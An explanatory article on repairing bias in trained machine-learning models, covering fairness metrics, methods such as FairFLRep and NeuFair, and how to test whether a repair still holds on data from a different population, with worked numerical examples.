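# Testing fairness repairs on the same data and on different data

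## What fairness repair is and how it is normally tested

Fairness repair means changing an already trained machine-learning model so that it treats groups of people, or individuals, more equally. An engineer looks for the parts of the model that contribute most to the unequal treatment, alters them or switches them off, and then checks the result on examples that were not used in the repair, usually from the same dataset. In practice, models are often used on people from outside that dataset, such as those who apply in another year, live in another region or attend another hospital. A repair that works on the original dataset may not work for these people, and researchers have tested this much less often.

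### A model that shortlists job applicants

Suppose a company buys a model to shortlist job applicants. The model is a classifier, which takes a description of an applicant (years of experience, qualifications, a test score) and assigns one of two labels, 1 for shortlist and 0 for reject. If it is a neural network, it consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, until the last layer produces a score that the model turns into a 1 or a 0. The weights determine how much each piece of information affects the score. During training, a program runs the network on past applications with known outcomes, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

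A sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups being compared, here sex. If the company's recruiters favoured men in the past, weights that favour men will also reduce the training error. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025), which presents a repair method of the same name, gives the example of a hiring model that is biased because it puts a high weight on gender instead of on skills or experience. Deleting the column that records sex does not reliably remove the bias, because other inputs, such as a career break, can carry much of the same information, and a network can learn the connection without anyone intending it.

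### Measuring the unfairness

Let 100 men and 100 women apply, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 15 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 42% |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified on the shortlist) | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified on the shortlist) | 30% | 20% |

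Write Ŷ for the model's decision and Y for the true label, with 1 for "qualified". Statistical parity difference (SPD), also known as demographic parity difference, compares the selection rates:

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man)| = |0.42 − 0.60| = 0.18

The outer bars take the absolute value, so the result shows the size of the gap but not its direction. A value of 0 means equality. Researchers commonly accept a value below 0.1, though Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, treats that figure as a convention with no legal force.

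Disparate impact (DI) makes the same comparison as a ratio:

DI = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) / P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

A ratio of 1 means equality. The ratio comes from American employment practice, where a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"). The shortlisting model fails this rule. Some papers report |1 − DI| instead, 0.30 in this case, so that lower is better on every measure.

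Neither measure takes any account of who was qualified. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) does, by comparing true positive rates:

EOD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1)| = |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15

The false positive rate gap is the matching comparison for unqualified applicants:

FPR gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 0)| = |0.20 − 0.30| = 0.10

In other words, an unqualified man is more likely to be accepted than an unqualified woman. Both measures depend on the true labels, but in hiring or criminal justice the record of who was "qualified" or who "reoffended" may be unreliable. Openja and colleagues consider it an advantage of SPD that it doesn't need these labels.

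The abbreviation EOD has two definitions. *NeuFair* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the equalised odds difference, the larger of the true positive and false positive rate gaps. The two definitions give the same value on the numbers above, but they would differ for a model with a wide false positive gap.

The measures can also conflict. A perfect model would shortlist every qualified applicant and nobody else. Its EOD and false positive gap would both be 0, but it would select 50% of the men and 40% of the women, for an SPD of 0.10. Reducing the SPD to 0 would require rejecting some qualified applicants or shortlisting some unqualified ones. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that several fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once when the groups' underlying rates differ, except under narrow conditions. A repair that improves one measure may therefore leave another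 unchanged or worsen it.

Individual fairness instead means that similar people should receive similar decisions. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a strict version, in which two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute must receive the same decision.

### Repair and the other fairness fixes

Researchers usually sort fairness fixes by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to past applications from successful women. In-processing changes how the model is trained. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model learns to predict each applicant's sex from the shortlisting model's output, and training penalizes the shortlisting model whenever that prediction is correct. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs. For example, the company might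 shortlist men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.5.

Repair changes the model itself after training. FairFLRep adjusts a small set of weights, while NeuFair switches neurons off. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) extended NeuFair's approach to large language models by switching off attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. Both NeuFair and *Attention Pruning* describe their methods as post-processing because they come after training, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes methods that edit a trained model as "model-level postprocessing". In this literature, "post-processing" can mean changing a model's outputs or changing its weights, so readers have to check which is meant.

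Ma and colleagues give two reasons to repair a model rather than retrain it. Retraining is expensive, and it requires the original training data, which may be private or held by the third party that supplied the model. A repair can use far less data. Their method, ProF, uses 100 repair examples, plus between 100 and 500 training examples that help it preserve accuracy. The full training set for Adult, a dataset of American census records much used in this field, has 38,438 entries.

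Repair requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents its shortlisting model through an interface that returns only predictions cannot repair it. Narla studies output fixes for this reason. But if an output fix sets separate thresholds for men and women, the company must know each applicant's sex when it makes the decision, and it will sometimes treat two people with equal scores differently.

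### Training data, repair data and test data

Researchers normally test a repair by splitting one dataset at random into parts. They use the training data to set the model's weights and the repair data to locate the fault and choose the change. They then compute the final score on test data that were not used in either step. Openja and colleagues keep their repair data out of training, whereas Ma and colleagues draw theirs from the training set. For NeuFair, Dasu and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing which neurons to switch off, and 20% for testing.

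Their results show why the last part of the data has to stay separate. NeuFair searches for a combination of neurons that gives a small gap on the repair data without much loss of predictive performance. The combination it picks will partly fit chance features of those examples. The table gives the average gap over ten runs, each with a new random split, for the better of NeuFair's two search methods. The gap is the larger of the two error-rate gaps.

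| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Repair data, before → after | Test data, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | 13.8% → 0.9% | 14.7% → 7.3% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 9.1% → 1.1% | 9.0% → 2.7% |
| Medical expenditure (race) | 20.2% → 4.6% | 20.6% → 8.4% |
| COMPAS, reoffending (sex) | 2.3% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 2.9% |

On the bank data, the repair removed more than 90% of the gap on the data used in the search and about half of it on fresh examples. On COMPAS, a set of records on American criminal defendants, the gap on the test data rose slightly. Dasu and colleagues attribute this to mild overfitting and a small initial gap, and the rise is well within the uncertainty of the average. Later work has done better on such tests. ProF, which targets individual fairness, left no unfair decisions around its repair examples and few in the rest of the same datasets.

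Other fixes also seem hard to justify when the starting gap is small. Narla applied group-specific thresholds, an output fix, in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to education. The thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that began with an SPD above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that began below 0.05. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the direction matches the COMPAS result.

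These are all same-setting tests. A random split gives each part the same mix of people, apart from chance, so a good score is evidence that the repair generalises to new examples, but not that it generalises to a new population. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* that traditional methods typically assume source and target data have identical distributions. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) make the same criticism of both group and individual fairness definitions in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. Some work does aim at a test set with a different distribution, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), which deals with image analysis, distinguishes it from work that tests on data distributed like the training data. But by Narla's account, most studies of fairness fixes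 still use one dataset at a time, often COMPAS, Adult or German Credit.

### What can change between source and target

Suppose the company repairs its model using applications to its head office and then uses it at a new branch. The head office is the source and the branch is the target. Any difference between the two in the distribution of inputs, outcomes and groups is a distribution shift, and different kinds of shift can undermine a repair in different ways.

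The inputs may change (covariate shift). For example, head office might attract mid-career applicants while the branch attracts recent graduates. A change of weights that evened out the treatment of experienced applicants may not help applicants with no experience.

The outcome rates may change (label shift). If 80% of each group is qualified at the branch, and the model's true and false positive rates stay as they were in the first table, the model shortlists 78% of the men (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%) and 64% of the women (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20%). Disparate impact rises from 0.70 to 0.82, so the model now passes the four-fifths rule, although the model itself has not changed. Its errors are as unequal as before, with EOD still at 0.15 and the false positive gap still at 0.10.

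The group proportions may change (demographic shift), as when half the applicants at head office are women but only a tenth at the branch are. Taturyan and colleagues consider a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall selection rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, which falls from 80% to 40% as π rises from 0 to 1, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a repair that has closed the gap keeps it closed if only the proportions change and the people within each group stay alike, which is a demanding condition. This reasoning also doesn't cover a case that Lin and colleagues raise, in which a group is absent from the source but appears in the target, because the repair had no examples of that group to work from.

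The relation between input and outcome may also change (concept shift). For example, ten years with a software package predicts success at head office but is a weak predictor at the branch, which uses a different package. Lin and colleagues consider concept shift harder to handle than a change in inputs or in outcome rates. They also list dependence shift, a change in the link between group and outcome, as when men are more often qualified than women at head office but less often at the branch.

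In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test sample's composition alone can change the scores. They tested eight ways of choosing or relabelling the worked examples that a language model reads in its prompt before it predicts, from an Adult record, whether a person earns over $50,000. Some test samples had equal shares of each group and outcome, while others kept the dataset's natural proportions. Each sample contained 512 people. Average SPD was 138.4% higher on the natural samples than on the balanced ones, and EOD was 49.7% higher. Some of the difference in EOD may be noise, because rebalancing does not in itself alter the true positive rate within a group, and a natural sample of 512 contains few high earners from the smaller groups. Even so, the scores changed while the dataset stayed the same. A move to another country or hospital usually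 changes several things at once, which Lin and colleagues call a hybrid shift, and a worse fairness score after the move does not show which change caused it.

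## How a repair is compared on the same and on different data

Suppose head office repairs its shortlisting model, the branch starts using it, and the gap in selection rates at the branch is then 0.15. This figure alone doesn't show whether the repair worked there, because the gap without the repair could have been 0.40 or 0.05. It also doesn't show how the branch compares with head office. The gap at head office could have fallen to 0, which is noticeably better than at the branch, or only to 0.14, which is about the same.

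### The five scores

Four measurements settle these questions. Let S₀ and S₁ be the gap on the source before and after the repair, and T₀ and T₁ the gap on the target before and after the same repair. All four should come from people whose records played no part in the repair. The share of the improvement that the target keeps is then:

share kept = (T₀ − T₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

A share of 1 means the whole improvement carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative share means the repair made the target less equal. The share is useless when the repair achieved little on the source, because the division then magnifies small errors. NeuFair's repair on COMPAS, for example, produced no improvement that could carry over. The four gaps should therefore always appear next to the share.

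Published comparisons often lack some of these figures. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four kinds of model with a fairness constraint on mortgage applications from one area of Boston and tested them on applications from another. This is fair training rather than repair, but the comparison has the same structure. The gap between men's and women's approval rates was larger in the new area for all four models. It rose from 8.7% to 30.6% for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and from 1.1% to 2.7% for the model that held up best. Accuracy also rose for all four, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the larger gaps. These gaps are S₁ and T₁. Without T₀, we can't tell whether the constraint reduced an even larger gap in the new area or made the gap worse.

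A fifth score, T\*, helps to explain a bad result. It is the gap on the target after a repair that uses the same method and the same number of examples, but takes those examples from the target. The gap is measured on people from the target who were not used in the repair. If T\* is small and T₁ is large, the method could repair the target, but the source repair failed to transfer. If both are large, the method cannot do much for this target wherever the repair data come from.

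### A constructed example

Suppose a model sorts applicants into high, middle and low scores and accepts only those with high scores. In group A, 60% score high, 20% middle and 20% low. In group B, the figures are 40%, 20% and 40%. The model accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap of 0.20.

The repair accepts some share of B's middle band, and the engineer picks the share that makes the gap smallest on the repair data. Here that share is the whole band, so the model now accepts 60% of each group and the gap is 0.

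At one branch, group A is the same as before, but 40% of group B score high, 5% middle and 55% low. The repair raises B's acceptance rate by only 5 points, which leaves a gap of 0.15. At another branch, 40% of B score high, 45% middle and 15% low. There the repair raises B's rate to 85%, and the gap is 0.25 in B's favour, which is larger than the gap without the repair.

| | Branch with few middle scores | Branch with many middle scores |
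|---|---|---|
| Source gap, before → after (S₀ → S₁) | 0.20 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 |
| Target gap before repair (T₀) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Target gap after source repair (T₁) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Share of improvement kept | 25% | −25% |
| Target gap after target repair (T\*) | 0.15 | 0 |

The fifth score separates the two branches. Where few people score in the middle, an engineer with local data would also accept the whole band and end up at 0.15. The repair falls short there because this kind of repair has too few people to work on, not because of the transfer. Where many people score in the middle, the engineer would accept four ninths of the band (20 of the 45 points) and close the gap completely, so the transfer caused the failure.

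The unrepaired model has a gap of 0.20 in all three places, so testing it would not have shown any difference between them. The absolute value of the gap would also hide that the disadvantage has moved from B to A at the branch with many middle scores.

Changing the weights can overshoot or undershoot in the same way, even though it uses no explicit rule about bands or groups. It raises some people's scores past the threshold, and the number of people it raises depends on how many scored just below the threshold.

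### The five scores in a language model

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring the fifth score. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, what price to offer for various products, and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for names that Americans associate with Black people. They measured bias as the average price for Black-associated names minus the average for white-associated names, divided by the pooled standard deviation, so 0 means the two averages are equal.

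The repair scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its weight, then switched off the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated ones. A version for attention heads was also tried. The target was always a set of ten purchase prompts, while the data used to find the faults varied.

| Prompts used to find the faults | Bias after switching off neurons | Bias after switching off attention heads |
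|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The tested purchase prompt itself | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The other nine purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The size of the bias fell by 0.52 when neurons were located on the tested prompt and by 0.22, or 42% of the attainable reduction, when they were located in other contexts. For attention heads, the share was only 5%.

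The figure of 0.07 overstates how well the local repair works, because the same prompt was used to find the faults and test the repair. The row for the other nine purchase prompts is a fairer fifth score, and measured against it, the neurons from other contexts achieved 56% of the attainable reduction. The repair from other contexts also switched off fewer neurons. For each of the last two rows, Ma, Salinas and colleagues switched off only the neurons that appeared in all nine sets, and the sets from different contexts had fewer neurons in common. Switching off the same number of neurons in each case would show how much of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong ones.

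### Which measures move when the model stays the same

A gap can also change with no change in how the model treats anybody. Let the base rate b be the share of a group that is truly qualified. The group's selection rate consists of the qualified people whom the model accepts and the unqualified people whom it accepts:

P(accept | group) = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

For the men in the shortlisting example, this is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

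The formula does not include group size, so a change in group proportions alone does not affect any of the gaps. It changes only figures for the whole population, such as overall accuracy.

SPD depends on base rates, so it generally changes when they do, while the error-rate gaps stay the same. Suppose a repair gives both sexes a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%. EOD is then 0 everywhere, and SPD is (0.90 − 0.30) times the difference in base rates. SPD is 0.06 at head office, where 50% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, and 0.30 at a branch where 70% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified.

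A repair designed to reduce SPD has the opposite weakness. It could equalise selection rates at head office by giving women a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%, since 0.90 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.6 is also 0.60. At a branch where only 10% of each sex is qualified, the model would then accept 36% of the men and 45% of the women. The gap in false positive rates is 0.10 in both places, but SPD rises from 0 to 0.09.

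All this assumes that people in the same group with the same outcome are alike in the source and target data. The TPR is an average over a group's qualified members, so it changes if the branch's qualified women have different careers from those at head office. Lin and colleagues define label shift only as a change in how common each outcome is. Under that definition, the people with each outcome may also differ, so error-rate gaps may still change in a study that reports a "label shift".

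Concept shift can have the reverse effect. If the same people apply but different ones turn out to be qualified, the model accepts the same applicants as before, so SPD stays the same even though the error rates can change.

| What changes, with all else fixed | SPD and disparate impact | EOD and false positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Base rates within groups | Usually move | Stay the same |
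| Inputs of people with the same group and outcome | Usually move | Usually move |
| Which inputs go with a good outcome | Stay the same | Usually move |

The case in the third row can be hard to spot. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 artificial loan applicants, each with an income and an age. Their model approves people whose income is above roughly 50 and almost ignores age. At first, age and income are unrelated, so applicants over and under 40 have the same approval rate. The shift then makes people with higher incomes younger on average, by 0.2 years for each unit of income. The overall spread of incomes does not change and about half the applicants are still over 40, so checking each column of the data separately would find very little. Yet these settings imply that the same model would approve about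 33% of the older group and 67% of the younger group.

Motta and colleagues' example also shows why the fifth score needs a fairness repair on target data and not just a model retrained there. The shift also made younger applicants more likely to count as good borrowers. When the researchers refitted the model for accuracy after the shift, the weight on age went from almost zero (0.011) to −3.451, so the retrained model used age directly.

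### Testing the derivation on balanced and natural samples

Li and colleagues tested the same eight language-model fixes on balanced and natural samples of Adult. The fixes choose or relabel the worked examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights. The researchers used 512 people per sample and repeated each test with three random seeds. SPD was 138.4% higher on the natural samples than on the balanced ones, EOD was 49.7% higher, and average odds difference (AOD), the mean of the true and false positive rate gaps, was 36.2% higher. They conclude that balanced tests make language-model fixes look fairer than they would be in use.

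Apart from chance variation, going from a balanced to a natural sample changes only the group proportions and the base rates, so SPD should change but AOD and EOD should not. Separating the results by task makes the puzzle clearer. The figures below are averages over the eight fixes, with the false positive gap calculated from AOD and EOD.

| Measure | Sex, balanced → natural | Race, balanced → natural |
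|---|---|---|
| SPD | 0.065 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.106 |
| EOD | 0.086 → 0.080 | 0.076 → 0.162 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.055 → 0.063 | 0.045 → 0.053 |

The rise in SPD is about what the formula gives. In Adult, roughly 30% of the men and 11% of the women earn over $50,000, whereas in a balanced sample both figures are 50%. The average difference between the true and false positive rates was about 0.46 on the balanced samples. Multiplying this by the 19-point difference in base rates gives an expected rise of 0.09 for sex, and the measured rise was 0.085. For race, the expected rise is about 0.05 and the measured rise was 0.06.

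EOD fell slightly for sex and more than doubled for race, so the average rise of 49.7% comes entirely from race. A rough calculation, not from Li and colleagues, suggests that noise can account for this rise. Adult has 48,842 records, including about 1,770 high-earning women and 1,080 high-earning non-white people. A natural sample of 512 therefore contains about 19 of these women and 11 of these non-white people, while a balanced sample contains 128 of either group.

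Judging by the accuracy and recall on the natural samples, the model recognised about 63% of high earners. For the 19 high-earning women, the standard error of that rate is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 19), or 0.11. For the roughly 104 high-earning men it is 0.05, so the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 0.12. EOD is an absolute value, so errors in either direction raise it instead of cancelling out. Even if the true gap were 0, the average measured gap would be about 0.10 for sex, 0.12 for race, and 0.05 on a balanced sample.

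The true gap is probably not 0. Allowing for noise, the balanced results fit a true gap of about 0.08 for sex and 0.07 for race. On natural samples, gaps of that size would produce average readings of about 0.12 and 0.13. Across the two tasks, EOD would then appear to rise by about 54% without any change in how the model treats people. The measured rise was 49.7%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation treats eight different fixes as if they were one model, but noise is clearly large enough to explain the result. The false positive gap supports this explanation. It is measured on low earners, who are plentiful in both kinds of sample, and it hardly moved.

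Li and colleagues found the balanced test significantly better in two thirds of their fairness comparisons. But each comparison pools 27 values, from three runs of each of nine methods (the eight fixes and an unrepaired baseline). If all nine methods used the same three samples, as the design suggests, an unlucky draw of 11 people would affect all nine at once, and the values would not be independent.

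The advice to test on realistic samples therefore holds for SPD, which depends on the population. For EOD, a balanced sample measures the same quantity more precisely than a realistic one does.

### Small groups and lucky splits

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that this upward bias affects many common measures of the differences between groups. For two groups, their result for the variance comes to this:

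expected (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + sampling variance of group 1 + sampling variance of group 2

The noise always adds to the gap. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, doesn't remove the problem, because each resample adds more noise. Lum and colleagues developed a correction for both sources of noise. After they applied it to a model trained on Adult, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

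A small target test set can make a repair appear to keep much less of its improvement than it does. Suppose a repair reduces the true gap from 0.10 to 0 on both source and target. The source test set is very large, but the target test set has only 19 qualified women and 104 qualified men. The average measured gap on the target would fall only from about 0.13 to about 0.10, so the repair would appear to have kept less than a third of its improvement even though it transferred perfectly.

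One safeguard is to shrink the source test until it has as many people in each combination of group and outcome as the other test, so that both have similar noise. Another is to average the signed gaps over many samples before taking the absolute value.

Many test sets contain too few people to estimate a group's true positive rate precisely. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to work out how many examples are needed to estimate a rate of biased labelling. The same bound applies to a true positive rate. Estimating the rate to within ε with 95% confidence takes ln(40) / (2ε²) people, which is 184 for a margin of 10 percentage points and 738 for 5 points. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any rate, but it applies to each group separately. A natural sample of Adult would need about 5,000 people to include 184 high-earning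 women.

With fewer people in the data, even the measured direction of a gap can be wrong. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), a model that predicted occupations usually had a lower true positive rate for one sex among surgeons, but the difference was reversed in some of the smaller samples. The test set for the smallest sample had only 41 predicted surgeons. The paper recommends comparing selection rates when data are scarce, because they were more stable. This advice is awkward for a test on a different population, because a change in base rates also changes selection rates.

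A single random split can also mislead in other ways. Black and colleagues trained each of their four kinds of model on ten random splits of the same mortgage data, again with a fairness constraint. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1% against about 9% to 11% for the others, but in its best split its gap was 6.7%, the smallest of the four. A company that tried ten splits and reported only the best one could therefore present the kind of model that was least fair on average as the fairest. On German Credit, a small set of loan records, logistic regression was again the least fair on average, with a gap of 9.2%, but its gap was only 0.8% in its best split.

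A repair's result depends on chance in the search for new weights as well as in the split. The search usually starts from random values, so two runs on identical data can end in different repairs. Repeating the whole process with new splits and new seeds shows how much the result varies. The repair should also be final before anyone looks at the target's test data. Otherwise the engineer can pick whichever run does well there, which in effect turns the target's test data into repair data.

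### Separating the location of a fault from its correction

A repair such as FairFLRep first selects which weights to change and then searches for their new values. Either step could fail on a new population. The weights that cause unfairness at head office may not be the ones that cause it at the branch, or they may be the same weights but need different values. Openja and colleagues use one repair dataset both to rank the weights and to score the candidate values, so a poor result elsewhere would not show which step failed. They did test leaving fairness out of one of the steps, but that changes the method rather than the data.

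A crossed design would vary the data for each step separately, with every version tested on the same held-out people from the target:

| | New values chosen on source data | New values chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights located on source data** | The carried-over repair (T₁) | Old locations, new values |
| **Weights located on target data** | New locations, old criteria | The local repair (T\*) |

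If using new values at the old locations worked as well as the local repair, the branch could keep head office's list of weights and search only for new values. If this worked no better than the carried-over repair, but new locations helped, the problem would be which weights are on the list. Every version of the search should use the same number of weights and steps. Otherwise, a better result might come from a stronger search rather than from better locations.

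The design also needs a version with randomly chosen weights, because location may not matter at all. Older work on repair suggests that it does. *Arachne* (2019), a general repair method on which FairFLRep builds, failed to produce any repairs when it searched over randomly selected weights. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) found that accuracy dropped sharply when its search changed random neurons. When it replaced its own way of locating faults with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the error responds to each weight, the search could still meet the fairness target, but accuracy again suffered.

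Work on language models, however, suggests that locating a fact or behavior in a model does not show where best to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that where a standard method located a fact was unrelated to where researchers could successfully edit it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch developed a way to find the best possible edit at any given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model to behave as desired.

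The two sets of results may be compatible. A weak search might need good locations to start from, while a very strong one can produce the desired behaviour from almost anywhere. This is only a guess, because the studies differ in models, tasks and types of edit. If it is right, a successful repair on the source is poor evidence that the chosen weights caused the unfairness, and there is less reason to expect the same weights to matter on the target.

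No published study of fairness repair appears to have run the full crossed design. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) perhaps comes closest, using one dataset to identify suspect neurons and another to adjust the model. For each class, it flags neurons whose median activation is higher on misclassified examples than on correctly classified ones. It then sets the flagged neurons to zero and retrains the last layer. Because each step has its own dataset, an experimenter can change one dataset without changing the other.

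But they aim to stop models from relying on misleading cues, such as identifying a waterbird by the water behind it, and they measure accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, rather than a fairness gap. They also retrain a whole layer, whereas FairFLRep searches for new values for a few selected weights. For repairs like FairFLRep's, it is still unknown whether the choice of weights or their new values are more likely to fail on another population.

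## How FairFLRep locates and changes biased weights

FairFLRep uses the same repair data to select weights and to find new values for them, so different data could change both the selection and the new values. Openja and colleagues adapted the method from Arachne, which does not account for whom a network's mistakes affect.

### The method it builds on

Arachne starts from examples that the network gets wrong. Searching for new values for every weight would take too much computation, so it considers only the weights that feed the last layer. For each one, it calculates a gradient loss and a forward impact. The gradient loss measures how much a small change in the weight affects the network's error on these examples. The forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the output, and is the weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from. Arachne keeps the two numbers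 separate because a weight can strongly influence the output without causing the mistake.

Arachne then drops any weight that is lower than another weight on both numbers. The remaining weights are known as the Pareto front. For example, if three weights have the values (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), Arachne drops only the third, because the second is higher on both numbers.

Finally, Arachne searches for new values for the weights on the front. *NeuRecover* (2022), which presents a later repair method, describes the aim of this search as correcting more of the misclassified examples. On one image classifier, Arachne reduced the most frequent type of mistake by 27.5%. But such a repair can raise accuracy and still leave one group with far more errors than another.

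### Scoring the weights by group

FairFLRep calculates versions of the same two numbers separately for different groups of people. For example, a model might predict whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman, and make more mistakes about women. FairFLRep sorts the repair data into four sets: women the model got wrong, men it got wrong, women it got right and men it got right. A trained model is usually right much more often than wrong, so FairFLRep uses only a random sample of the correct cases, equal in number to the mistakes.

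Let g be either the gradient loss or the forward impact of a weight, calculated on one of the four sets. The weight's score is:

score = W_neg × g(women, wrong) / (1 + g(men, wrong)) − W_pos × g(women, right) / (1 + g(men, right))

FairFLRep gives each weight one score for gradient loss and one for forward impact. A weight scores highly if it matters a lot to the mistakes about women but little to the mistakes about men or to the correct decisions about women. FairFLRep then selects the weights on the Pareto front of the two scores.

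W_neg and W_pos depend on how unevenly the model treats the groups. Openja and colleagues illustrate them with a sample of five women and five men, in which the model misclassifies three women and one man. If the four mistakes were split evenly between the groups, misclassified women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the sample, but they make up 0.3. Dividing the expected share by the observed one gives 0.67 for women. The same calculation for men gives 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. W_neg is then 2 / 0.67 = 3.

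The group sizes and the overall error rate cancel out of this calculation, so both factors reduce to simple ratios:

W_neg = error rate for women / error rate for men = (3/5) / (1/5) = 3

W_pos = accuracy for men / accuracy for women = (4/5) / (2/5) = 2

To see how they affect the scores, take two invented weights with the following gradient losses:

| People in the repair data | Weight w₁ | Weight w₂ |
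|---|---|---|
| Women, wrong | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Men, wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Women, right | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Men, right | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The score of w₁ is 3 × 0.72/1.20 − 2 × 0.55/1.10 = 0.80, and the score of w₂ is 3 × 0.44/1.10 − 2 × 0.18/1.20 = 0.90. Although w₁ is more strongly linked to the mistakes about women, w₂ ranks higher because changing it would put fewer correct decisions about women at risk.

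### How other repair data would change the scores

Now keep the gradient losses as they are and change only the error rates in the repair data:

| Error rate, women | Error rate, men | W_neg | W_pos | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

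When both error rates halve, the model still makes three times as many mistakes about women as about men, but w₁ now ranks above w₂. The order depends only on the ratio of the two factors, because multiplying every score by the same number changes neither the ranking nor the Pareto front. Writing e for each group's error rate, this ratio is:

W_neg / W_pos = [e(women) × (1 − e(women))] / [e(men) × (1 − e(men))]

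As a result, the ratio is 1 when the error rates are 80% and 20%, the same as when two groups have equal error rates. The scores in the last row of the table are four times those in the row above it, so FairFLRep would treat a very unequal model as if these factors contained no information about bias. Error rates as high as 80% are unusual, and below 50% the ratio rises with the error rate for women, as expected.

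Chance can also alter the factors. Suppose the repair data contain 500 women and 500 men, and the model misclassifies 30 of the women and 20 of the men. W_neg is then 1.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.6. Two repair sets from the same distribution could therefore produce noticeably different scores, and a distribution shift would add to this variation.

In practice the gradient losses and forward impacts would change too. FairFLRep calculates a weight's forward impact by multiplying the weight by the average activation of the neuron it comes from. It divides this by the total of these products for all weights that feed the same output, then multiplies the result by how strongly the final prediction responds to that output. If the people in the repair data rarely activate a neuron, the weights leading out of it will usually have little forward impact.

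Suppose one neuron in the shortlisting model responds to career breaks, which many women at head office have had, and the weight from this neuron lowers their scores. FairFLRep could find this weight using head office data and change it by, say, +0.3. An applicant who activates the neuron at a level of 2 would gain 0.6 in the last layer. At a branch where everyone is a recent graduate with no career breaks, the neuron stays at 0 and the change has no effect. If the women there score lower for some other reason, the repair doesn't fix it. FairFLRep would probably not list this weight if it used the branch's own data.

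### What SettSame and SettDiff mean

Openja and colleagues call the gender classifier a case of SettSame because the attribute it predicts, gender, is also the sensitive attribute. In SettDiff the two attributes differ, as when a model predicts gender and the researcher compares its treatment of Black and white people. The shortlisting model is also a SettDiff case, since it predicts who is qualified and the company compares men with women. In both settings, the repair data and the test data come from the same dataset, although the labels are easy to misread as "same data" and "different data".

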